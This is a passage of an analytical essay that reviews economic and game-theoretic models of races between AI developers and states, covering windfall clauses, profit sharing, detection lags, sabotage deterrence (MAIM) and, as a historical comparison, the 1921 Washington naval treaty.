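Lower enmity makes the leader safer, so developers could improve safety by making defeat less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds one such arrangement, a windfall clause, to the model. Under this clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. The donation is a side payment to the world at large, and rivals benefit only as far as they care about the causes.

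Let *t* be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let *w* be how bad the companies think the donation is, on a scale from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause reduces the value of winning from 1 to 1 − *tw*, and it multiplies the enmity by

(1 − *t*) / (1 − *tw*).

The table uses an enmity of 0.4 and a *w* of 0.2.

| Lead | Safety without a pledge | Safety if the winner gives away half | Pledge needed for complete safety |
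|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 79% |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 98% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Giving away half the prize multiplies safety by 1.8 at any lead. That adds 20 percentage points at a lead of 0.1, two points at 0.01 and nothing at a tie. As the lead shrinks, only pledging nearly the whole prize raises safety by much.

The companies are also more willing to pledge that much when they are close. A leader with a lead of 0.01 expects only 0.025 without the clause, because a disaster will almost certainly destroy the prize. If it pledges 98%, it expects 0.80, most of it from the good that the donation does. Bova and colleagues find that a leader who already knows everyone's capabilities will join a clause strong enough for complete safety if

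*w* ≤ 1 / (1 + *s*),

where *s* is its safety without the clause. At an *s* of 0.8, it joins if it thinks the donation at most 56% as bad as a disaster. At 0.025, it joins at anything up to 98%. A leader that would be completely safe anyway has nothing to gain. The companies may also sign before anyone knows who is ahead. In the paper's standard case, with two companies and an enmity of 0.5, they would then pledge the whole prize if *w* is no more than about 0.4.

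These results assume that the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, and that the winner then pays. Bova and colleagues test whether a company would want to leave after learning who is ahead, and find that it rarely would, although the leader would like to weaken the terms. They do not apply the same test to a company that has already won safely. Such a company poses the commitment problem again, because it gains by keeping the money and, as they acknowledge, might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

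Paying the rival directly lowers enmity faster than a donation of the same size. If two developers with an enmity of 1 agree that the winner will give the loser a share *t* of the prize, their enmity falls to (1 − 2*t*)/(1 − *t*). With a lead of 0.1, a share of 25% raises safety from 0.10 to 0.15, and the leader expects slightly more than it would without the deal, even after paying. A share of 47% makes the race completely safe, and the leader expects 0.53 instead of 0.10.

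With a lead of 0.01, the loser's share of the winnings must be 49.7%. A share of 45% gives a safety level of only 0.055. Evenly matched developers would therefore have to divide the winnings almost equally, because they would still race for any real advantage left to the winner. They could swap equity before the race to avoid relying on the winner's promise to share. But two companies that each own nearly half of the other have almost merged, and a competition authority would probably treat the swap as a merger.

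### Luck, and knowing how close the rivals are

The derivation assumed that everyone knows the lead. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when the teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that ability decides the race more than cutting corners does. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and the enmity is 1:

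| What the teams know | Two teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 60% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 61% |

Knowing everyone's capabilities increases the danger here because the leader takes risks when it sees another team close behind. Extra teams increase it because they shrink the average lead, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.4 with four. But when enmity and μ are both low, knowing everyone's capabilities can be safer than each team knowing only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the chance of disaster is then 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

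Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, object that in this model the team with even the smallest advantage always wins. In their version, a higher score only improves the odds. When two teams learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners. The second effect is stronger only if small advantages nearly always decide the race. In a more random race, open information is often safer because most teams, except those that are close, respond to the randomness by taking more precautions. Even in such a race, publishing accurate capability scores may do little to keep developers from cutting corners if they turn out to be evenly matched.

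When luck also affects who wins, a tie no longer makes disaster certain. Suppose a team's chance of winning follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve in its score advantage, with steepness *m*. Two evenly matched teams then choose a safety level of 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is their enmity. If a score advantage of 0.1 gives a 73% chance of winning, *m* is 10, and the teams choose a safety level of 0.2 when enmity is 1 and 0.5 when it is 0.4. A profit-sharing deal that cut enmity from 0.4 to 0.2 would make them completely safe. Sharing profits therefore helps evenly matched developers as long as neither can be sure that a little more speed will win.

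Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the losers' systems are dangerous too, the risk goes up, because teams that are behind take fewer precautions and each team relies on the others to be careful.

A small gap may be safer than a large one when rivals are hostile enough. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study races between states in *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022). According to Emery and colleagues' summary of an earlier version, a larger gap raises the risk of disaster when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. One possible reason is that a state far behind an enemy has little to lose by taking risks. If so, a pact that preserves a large lead could be dangerous between hostile states, even though the leader prefers it.

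A state that is behind could also agree not to pursue one kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries in return. *The IAEA Solution* finds that such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being first are high, it prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two states.

### More developers with the same resources

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team is given a capability and chooses only its level of safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources, such as money and computing power, between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

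They find that the expected value of AGI to the firm that builds it turns from positive to negative once the number of firms exceeds a critical level, but that firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), an article by her university's policy school, that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. For example, suppose success is worth 100 to the winner, and a catastrophe, which has a 60% probability, costs every firm 100. Winning then has an expected value of −20. If a rival is going to build AGI regardless, a firm that stays out expects −60, while one that joins with an even chance of winning expects −40. Joining is therefore the better choice, although both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI.

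The critical number of firms also determines whether more computing power is dangerous. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, they put some of the extra resources into safety and the risk of catastrophe can fall, but above the critical number the risk rises. A side payment in computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a race between two developers but increase it in a race between ten.

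A firm can sometimes gain by slowing down on its own. If it credibly commits to spending more on safety, its rivals face less pressure and should slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. Whether the firm gains depends on how much they slow down. In the earlier example, two equal developers raced for a prize of 100 with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and each expected 40. If one slows down and its chance of winning falls to 45%, it gains only if the risk drops below about 11%. If its chance falls to 30%, it loses even if the risk disappears, because it then expects only 30.

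*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, players compete through a risky activity that threatens them all if it exceeds an unknown limit. The danger appears once there are two competitors, and further competitors make the players less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity are stable. In this model, removing one of four developers would do little good unless it was the most reckless one, and might make the others more reckless. The effect of adding competitors therefore depends on how competition creates the danger, and the theory doesn't settle which model fits AI better.

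### Waiting for a rival to go first

All these models assume that a developer wants to be first, but *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives a reason to be second. Two firms each have a finished system that may be unsafe, and each can release it now or test it privately and release it later. Releasing first wins a larger share of the market, but it also reveals whether the system is safe. Because the two firms use similar methods, a firm that waits learns something about its own system from the other's release.

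The outcome depends on how likely the systems are to be unsafe. If the risk is fairly low, both firms may release too early, even though they would earn more together by waiting. If it is higher, each may hold back, hoping the other will experiment first, even if they would earn more by both releasing early. If it is very high, neither releases early, and an agreement would change nothing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by comparison, the leader takes no precautions at a tie even though disaster is certain.

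In the middle case, one firm might pay the other to release early. Suppose an early release costs a firm 4 on average, and the lesson is worth 3 to each firm. Together they gain 2 from a single release, but neither will go first unless the other pays it at least 1. The public may lose from such a deal. Choi and colleagues show that if a catastrophe would greatly harm society, it is usually best for neither firm to release early.

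Similar technology also makes early release more tempting. If one firm's system turns out to be safe, its rival's probably will too, so the firm that waited will have to compete for customers against an established product. Each firm may also release early only because it expects the other to. If so, a believable promise by one firm to wait could be enough to keep both from releasing early.

The paper assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent further harm. This assumption fits a chatbot better than a model with stolen or published weights. The paper also covers only the release of finished systems, not the pace of training.

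### What people did in an experimental race

The models differ on whether being level or being behind is more dangerous. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in a simplified race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 choices by 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each running an imaginary technology company and choosing safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race.

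The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Players also earned a few points in each round, and more for unsafe choices. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of this was the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

A player who was level with their rival had a strong reason to choose unsafe development. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose safe development would get 59 points each. If one of them made a single unsafe choice, that player would win outright and could expect about 99 points, even with the maximum risk set at 90%.

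Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. They found neither effect. From the second round on, players in both groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time. In a group the researchers added later, with a 10% maximum, players chose it 64% of the time. That group hardly faced a dilemma, since two players who were always unsafe would expect 61 points each, slightly more than if both had been safe.

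The rival's last move was the best predictor of what a player would do. After a round in which the player had chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80% higher if the rival had been unsafe. Position mattered less consistently than the paper's title suggests. Its full statistical model implies the following changes in the odds for each step that a player was ahead:

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice per step ahead |
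|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

After a round of mutual safe play, players who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe play. The evidence is weak (*p* = 0.048), and it is not statistically significant if the model leaves out the player's first choice. After a round of mutual unsafe play, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to keep playing unsafely. Fernández Domingos and Han looked at position only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that the associations may not be causal.

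Their model assumes that position has a linear effect from behind to ahead, so it cannot detect an effect specific to being level. The result after mutual safety fits the idea that falling behind tempts people more than being level does, but the experiment does not test this directly. Unlike in the race models, a setback in the experiment hurt only the winner, so a player had no reason to fear a rival's carelessness. The players also could not make promises or pay each other to be safe.

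## Threats to resume the race or to sabotage a rival

Unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, AI companies can respond to each other, because they see each other's releases and any of them can speed up when a rival does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study when the prospect of such a response is enough to hold back two profit-seeking firms without a government or contract to restrain them.

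### Two firms that can change speed at any moment

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the distance it has covered. The safety line, which represents safety research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below this line. While the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. The hazard is the rate at which a disaster may strike. At a constant hazard of 0.7, the firms have about a 50% chance of avoiding disaster for one unit of time.

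A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both earn more if they advance together. They care only about profits, discounted at rate *r*, so harm to outsiders does not restrain them.

When two level firms both pace, they move along the safety line together at speed *g*. If both race, they go faster by 1 − *g*, which raises both firms' profits at the rate (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the hazard is below this rate, racing is worth more to both firms than pacing. Pacing then cannot last, because a firm that races gets at least the joint racing payoff whatever its rival does.

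The second cutoff concerns a firm that is on the safety line, slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what. By keeping to speed *g* for a while, the firm avoids the hazard but gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α. If the hazard exceeds this amount, the firm does better by holding back even against this rival, so racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium.

Take α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, with a constant hazard above the line. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1.0. Below 0.5 only racing lasts, above 1.0 only pacing does, and in between both are possible. Per unit of current profit, pacing forever is worth

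1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)),

and racing forever is worth

1 / (*r* − α + β + hazard).

At a hazard of 0.7, each firm's payoff is 0.400 if both pace and 0.370 if both race. Both would be 8% better off pacing, but if each expects the other to race, they race.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. With the same numbers and a hazard of 0.7, pacing is impossible if *g* is below 0.3, and racing everywhere is not an equilibrium if *g* is above 0.65. Sharing safety research can therefore make a pact possible. But the paper finds that if the hazard starts at zero on the safety line and rises steadily above it, a race remains possible even when safety progress is close to the maximum speed of development.

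### Why the threat to race is credible

Suppose both firms pace, and each threatens to race forever if the other ever departs from the safety line. Carrying out the threat would hurt the firm that made it, because racing is worth less than pacing. But once the rival is racing for good, the firm does best to race as well. Measured in logarithms, falling one unit of capability behind would lower its profit by 2 and its total exposure to disaster by at most 0.7/(1 − 0.5), or 1.4. In Schelling's terms, the firm is only threatening to do what it would want to do anyway.

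Resuming the race is also the harshest credible threat in this range, because a firm can always race and so can't be held below its racing payoff. The paper shows that, from a level start on the safety line, two firms can keep pacing forever exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to them as racing. Above a hazard of 1.0 the threat is no longer credible, but the firms don't need it, because each prefers to pace regardless of what the other does.

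A threat to race forever after a breach may not be fully credible, because soon after the breach both firms would gain by forgiving it and going back to pacing. A firm that expects forgiveness has less to fear from a breach. In the example, however, forgiveness benefits both firms only briefly. Capabilities already above the safety line remain dangerous during a pause, so the firms must bear the hazard until safety catches up. At a hazard of 0.7, two evenly matched firms prefer to keep racing once they are more than 0.035 units above the line, which they reach after racing for 0.07 units of time.

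### Why a leader may wait for its rival

In the paper's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. Until then, the leader may hold to the safety line, or pause altogether if it is above the line. The leader gives up its lead by waiting, and in return its rival will pace once they are level. If the leader kept racing, it would keep its lead, but the hazard would remain.

With the numbers above and the leader on the safety line, the leader waits only if its lead is less than about 0.1 units of capability. A leader with a lead of 0.1 earns 34% more than its rival. At a lead of 0.05, waiting is worth 0.383 to the leader per unit of its current profit, compared with 0.370 for racing. But if the rival keeps racing after it catches up, waiting is worth only 0.361. A leader that doubts that its rival will stop will therefore not wait, even when its lead is small.

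A larger lead leaves room for a side payment, which the paper does not consider. If the lead is 0.2, the leader loses 0.017 by waiting and the follower gains 0.082, both per unit of the leader's current profit. Any payment between those amounts would leave both better off, provided the follower pays before it catches up.

If *r* plus the hazard is less than α, patient firms can both earn more than they would by pacing if they take turns, with one racing while the other waits. The waiting firm in effect gives up market share and expects the same in return, and if either firm departs from the arrangement, they race permanently. The firms earn the extra profit by accepting some risk of disaster. The worked example does not meet the condition, because *r* plus the hazard is 3.7 and α is 2.

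### How quickly a breach must come to light

All of this assumes that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. The paper then supposes that an internal model becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed detection lag *L*. If a firm secretly races while its rival is still pacing, it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* by the time the rival finds out and starts to race, and it never loses that lead.

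With a constant hazard, the paper's formula for the value of cheating becomes

*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−*kL*)) / *k* + e^(−*kL*) / *m*,

where *k* = *r* − α + β*g* + hazard and *m* = *r* − α + β + hazard. The first term is what the cheater earns before discovery, and the second is what it earns afterwards. At a hazard of 0.7, *k* is 2.2 and *m* is 2.7. If discovery is immediate, cheating is worth 0.370, the same as an open race. It reaches 0.400, the value of pacing, when the lag is 0.197. Pacing therefore lasts only if a breach comes to light within about 0.20 units of time.

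| Hazard | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Longest lag at which pacing lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | pacing never lasts |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | any |

The length of one unit of time depends on the annual discount rate that *r* = 3 represents. At 30% a year, one unit is ten years and the firms have two years to discover a breach. At 100% a year, they have seven months. Two firms that disagree about the danger also disagree about how much inspection they need. A firm that puts the hazard at 0.6 will want a detection lag less than half as long as one that puts it at 0.7.

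Fiercer rivalry requires faster detection. If α is 6 and β is 5, pacing and racing are worth the same as before, because their values depend only on the difference between α and β. But a lead is worth much more, so the longest tolerable lag falls from 0.20 to 0.03.

A firm can make pacing easier to sustain by committing to reveal its progress before deployment. The paper suggests doing this by placing an evaluator, such as the testing organisation METR, inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promoted this idea in September 2026.

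### Why equals can restrain each other here

Two equally capable firms may hold back indefinitely here, unlike the equally capable teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model. One reason is that the firms can respond to each other. If they chose only once, the effect would resemble an endless lag before a rival responds, and at a hazard of 0.7 cheating would be worth 0.455, more than pacing.

Yet at a hazard of 1.0 or more, pacing holds at any lag, so the chance to respond cannot be the whole explanation. Pacing also holds because a slight lead brings only slightly more profit here, not the entire prize. A firm that expects a small lead to decide everything has a stronger reason to cheat than these numbers reflect.

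The paper covers only two firms, so it leaves out the difficulty of trusting several rivals at once. In its model, safety advances at a known speed that the firms cannot change. In practice, developers disagree about how safe their systems are, so one could sincerely believe that it is pacing while another accuses it of racing. Observations in the model are late but never wrong, so a false alarm cannot start a permanent race.

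### When a rival cannot see that a firm has stopped

When information flows slowly, developers may also fail to see that a rival has shown restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at full speed until they stop, and cannot restart once they have stopped. The danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped.

If two firms can each see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point at which it would prefer to stop if its rival had stopped. Either firm can therefore stop there first and count on the other to follow. The same holds for more than two firms, since each firm that stops knows all the others will see it.

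Competition still takes the technology further than a single firm would. In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows as the technology advances. If the firms split the market equally no matter what they did, they would stop at a hazard of 0.3. When market share depends on relative capability, the last firm stops at a hazard between 0.43 and 0.8. The upper limit depends on how much a firm gains by moving ahead of an equally capable rival.

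If news of a stop travels slowly, the firm that stops first falls behind a rival that is still developing, and the hazard continues until the rival finds out. When the average delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, so racing forever is an equilibrium, and disaster is certain. When the delay is shorter, both eventually stop, but each wants the other to stop first, so they continue development somewhat too far.

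Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is of a type that never stops. If trust is low, two rational firms race until a disaster occurs. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end. If trust is high, the chance that they race forever becomes very small. Faster detection does not always help at intermediate trust, because a firm then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. Some improvement in monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, and further improvement can restore it.

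Developers that want to pause therefore need a way to show that they have paused, rather than just announce it, even before anyone suspects them of cheating.

### Punishing unsafe rivals or helping safe ones

Carrying out a threat to race harms a rival only by reducing its safety and market share. A developer could instead slow down an unsafe rival or speed up a safe one. The computer scientist The Anh Han and several co-authors compare these two approaches in a series of models where developers imitate whichever strategy earns the most.

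*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race much like the one in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, except that the first developer to cover a fixed distance wins. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and an unsafe one at a higher speed *s*. A developer that is always unsafe loses everything with probability *p*.

Suppose that *s* is 1.5 and *p* is 0.6, and count the prize per round of a safe race as 1. These are then the approximate payoffs per round when the prize is far larger than everything else:

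| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 0.6 | 0.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones whenever *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 0.33 here. But safe development spreads by imitation only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between these values the dilemma zone.

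Copying the rival's last move does not help in a short race, because a small head start decides the outcome. A developer that starts safe and then copies an unsafe rival has already lost a round, and therefore the prize. Here too, equals fail to restrain each other even though they can respond to each other's moves. In long races, where developers earn more from their products along the way than from the prize, safe developers and copying developers take over the population even at a *p* of 0.6.

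Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, add two types of safe developer. A punisher gives up some of its own speed to slow a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, and a rewarder does the same to speed up a rival that was safe. As examples, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts suggest in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* that teams could refuse to share knowledge with an unsafe developer or damage its reputation, so that it struggles to recruit staff. They could also share knowledge and experience with a safe developer.

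In this model, punishment works even if it slows the punisher as much as the target. If both lose 1 unit of speed, the risk above which punishers prevail over unsafe developers falls from 0.78 to about 0.60. If both lose 1.5, it falls to 0.33, and the dilemma zone disappears. A loss of 1 brings the punisher to a standstill, while the unsafe rival continues at 0.5 and still wins. Punishment of this strength works only because the rival gets the prize later and so earns less per round. A developer that wanted to prevent an unsafe system from being built at all would only delay it.

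Rewards help only if they add more speed than they cost. The corresponding threshold is

1 − (1 + boost − cost) / (3*s*).

The threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44 if a reward costs 1.5 and adds 3, but it doesn't change if the cost and the boost are equal. Rewarders remain rare because other safe developers accept rewards without giving any. Rewarders still help safe development spread, because they displace unsafe developers before the safe developers who give nothing displace them.

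| Risk of a setback (*s* = 1.5) | Effect of punishment | Effect of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | If cheap and strong, suppresses fast development that pays off for the developers as a group | No harm |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Raises safety, usually at least as much as reward does | Raises safety if the boost exceeds the cost, and works better than punishment if both are large |
| Above 0.78 | Unnecessary, since developers are already safe | Unnecessary |

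When punishers and rewarders are both present, punishers tend to replace rewarders because they don't use up resources rewarding each other. Han and colleagues nevertheless recommend rewards when nobody knows how great the risk is, because a mistaken reward does less damage than a mistaken sanction. If the risk is clearly high, they prefer sanctions. They measure what is best for the group by the developers' average payoff, so the case for tolerating unsafe development at low risk is weaker if a failure would mostly harm the public.

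A coordinating body may do better than individual developers. Han and colleagues cite earlier research which found that institutions worked better when they first rewarded cooperation and then switched to punishment once enough participants cooperated than when they used either method alone. They suggest that such an institution for AI could control access to a shared pool of knowledge and tools.

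### Threatening to disable a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a more drastic option for states, which is to deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to disable any project that attempts it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that kept nuclear powers from attacking each other.

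The argument starts with a state that tries to be the first to build superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. If the state loses control of the system, every state is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. Either way, rivals have reason to stop the project before it is finished, and a state that expects this will not start one. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the major powers are already in this position, and that this deterrence requires only a shared understanding of the situation, not lengthy treaty negotiations.

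Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects, prefer it to a voluntary moratorium, which they expect states to break unless someone threatens force. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the injured firm responds to a breach by joining the race. Under MAIM, the injured state responds by stopping the offender, which would leave the world safer if the response stayed limited.

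The proposal rests on several conditions:

- **Visibility.** Each state must know what its rivals are building. It can rely partly on intelligence, and it can use the threat of an attack to demand inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that AI inspectors could one day check a site and report only whether it complies, without revealing its secrets.
- **Agreed red lines.** States must be able to tell a project that aims at dominance from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services.
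- **Limited escalation.** Each side must know which responses to expect, from spying through covert and open interference to physical attack and wider hostilities, so that it does not mistake a limited act for the start of a war. Placing data centres far from cities would reduce the harm if deterrence failed.
- **Continued vulnerability.** No state may protect its projects so well that the threat loses its force. The model here is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences.
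- **Rational governments.** Large stocks of AI chips must stay out of the hands of extremists and small hostile states.

Deterrence through threats of sabotage is in tension with ordinary safety commitments. Companies promise to guard their models against theft and tampering, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want tighter security against terrorists and criminals. But security that keeps out criminals also makes it harder for a foreign government to carry out its threat. A company that fully kept its security promises could therefore weaken the deterrence meant to restrain its own government.

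### Objections and answers

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which also opposes an AI race, objects that MAIM could lead to military escalation. If projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a missile strike would be the only threat left, making the standoff dangerously unstable.

*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates part of this objection. Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and want states to have less violent options so that they don't have to resort to such attacks. They also doubt that a state could protect its projects fully. Burying a large data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could interfere before it was finished. They add that states could agree not to attempt such protection. These answers make the unstable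 case less likely, but don't show that it would be manageable if it arose.

A second objection concerns the comparison with nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear power would strike first. The prize from striking must be worth more than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π,

where *I* is the cost of striking, *D* is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the strike prevents retaliation. If *I* is 10 and π is 50%, the prize must exceed 120 when *D* is 100, and 1,020 when *D* is 1,000. More destructive retaliation therefore makes restraint more attractive.

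In that paper's AI race, nobody can retaliate after the winner has deployed its system, and waiting does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe has no effect on a state's decision to deploy. MAIM is meant to supply the missing retaliation. A nuclear power can respond after an attack has landed, but a state relying on MAIM must recognise a dangerous project, decide to act and succeed before the project is finished. The shorter the final stage of development, the faster the state must detect the project.

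Having to act early makes mistakes more likely, especially when several powers are involved. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect an attack if any rival considers its project an unacceptable risk. The limit for every state therefore depends on its most alarmed rival. If each of three rivals has an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is 27%. Inspections would lower that chance, but the states would first have to agree on what inspectors should look for.

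The idea has remained influential and disputed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mentions a 2026 plan by the AI Futures Project, alongside MAIM, as a sketch of how threats against data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several critical responses, including a working paper by Burdette and Demelash at RAND on the risks of preventive attack, and Wildeford and Delaney's "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

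### Whether sabotage threats require parity in AI

A state can stop a rival's AI project without having an equally good one if it can find and damage the project, or threaten something else the rival values. A state with strong intelligence services and weapons could therefore take part in MAIM even if it were well behind in AI, but a company with an excellent model would be unable to take part without such means.

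Being behind may make a state's threat of sabotage more credible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 100 to a state, that losing and a catastrophe are each worth −50, and that the race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If one state attacks the other's project, the other retaliates in kind, so both projects end and each state gets 0. A state with a 20% chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs expects −26 from letting the race continue, so it would rather attack as long as the harm it suffers from any wider conflict is less than 26. The leader, with an 80% chance, expects 46 and would rather let the race continue.

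If the two states are evenly matched, each has an expected payoff of 10 from the race, and neither would carry out the threat even if attacking carried no penalty. In this example, a state prefers mutual disabling only if its chance of winning is below about 42%. Two equal states could therefore find MAIM less credible than a leader and a follower would, unless they thought the race was more dangerous. If the risk of catastrophe were above one in three, each would prefer to disable both projects.

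With four equally capable states, each has a one-in-four chance of winning and an expected payoff of −20. If an attack would end all four projects, any of them would have reason to attack. This makes the threat credible again, but it also raises the risk that a state carries it out too early. Each state would also prefer that another attack and bear the cost of the conflict, so a project might go ahead because everyone is waiting for somebody else to stop it.

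A large lead in AI could eventually remove the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that advanced AI might produce missile defences or other weapons that leave rivals unable to strike back. MAIM can therefore work between states with unequal AI, but only until the leader can use its AI to protect itself. A follower that expects this has a reason to act early, while its threat is still credible.

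## Five naval powers, 1921–1936

Nobody has yet tested a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project, but governments have often threatened to outbuild each other. In 1921, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning new battleships that all three would have preferred not to pay for. Together with two weaker naval powers, France and Italy, they negotiated a treaty in Washington that stopped most of this construction. American codebreakers were reading Japan's cables, so the records show both what Japan demanded and what it would have accepted.

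### Three building programmes

In 1916, the United States adopted a programme to build ten battleships and six battle cruisers, which were faster than battleships and usually had thinner armour. Treaties call both types capital ships. By November 1921, it had finished one and spent more than $330 million on the other 15, according to Harding and Hughes (1921) in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*. Japan planned eight battleships and eight battle cruisers. Markle (1985) writes in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* that as much as a third of Japan's national budget went into naval construction.

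Britain still had the largest fleet, but the American and Japanese programmes would soon have put both countries ahead of it in modern ships. Britain had cancelled three large battle cruisers at the end of the First World War, hoping the Americans would slow down too. They did not, and in the winter of 1920–21 the British government reluctantly decided to build again, as Goldstein and Maurer (1994) recount in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*.

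### Hughes's offer

The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference on 12 November by proposing that the three leading navies stop building capital ships for ten years and scrap many of those they had. Most delegates had expected a speech of welcome.

| Country | New ships to give up | Older ships to scrap | Total tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 | 845,740 |
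| Britain | 4 | 19 | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 | 10 | 448,928 |

Japan would also drop eight ships it had planned but not started. Britain had already scrapped some of the 19 older ships on its list.

Hughes based each navy's share on its existing strength, including the work already done on unfinished ships, so the countries didn't have to agree on who would have won a naval race. He thought that if each country argued from its own needs, the figures would only go up. His plan gave the United States, Britain and Japan a ratio of 10:10:6. The final treaty limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each.

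The Americans gave up the most by accepting this. Their building programme would have given them the strongest battle fleet by the mid-1920s, and they settled for equality with Britain. In return, they avoided the expense of completing the programme, and Britain ended an alliance with Japan that Washington had seen as a danger.

### A threat that Congress might not have funded

A month before the conference, President Harding told a journalist that if polite talk failed and "it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it". The country had the means to do so, as the Wikipedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* puts Japan's economy at 18% of the size of America's.

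It is less clear whether Congress would have paid. Two senators in the American delegation, Henry Cabot Lodge and Oscar Underwood, told a fellow delegate there was no chance that Congress would fund the navy's plans for a large fleet and fortified Pacific bases. The American threat was therefore weaker than the country's shipbuilding capacity alone would have made it.

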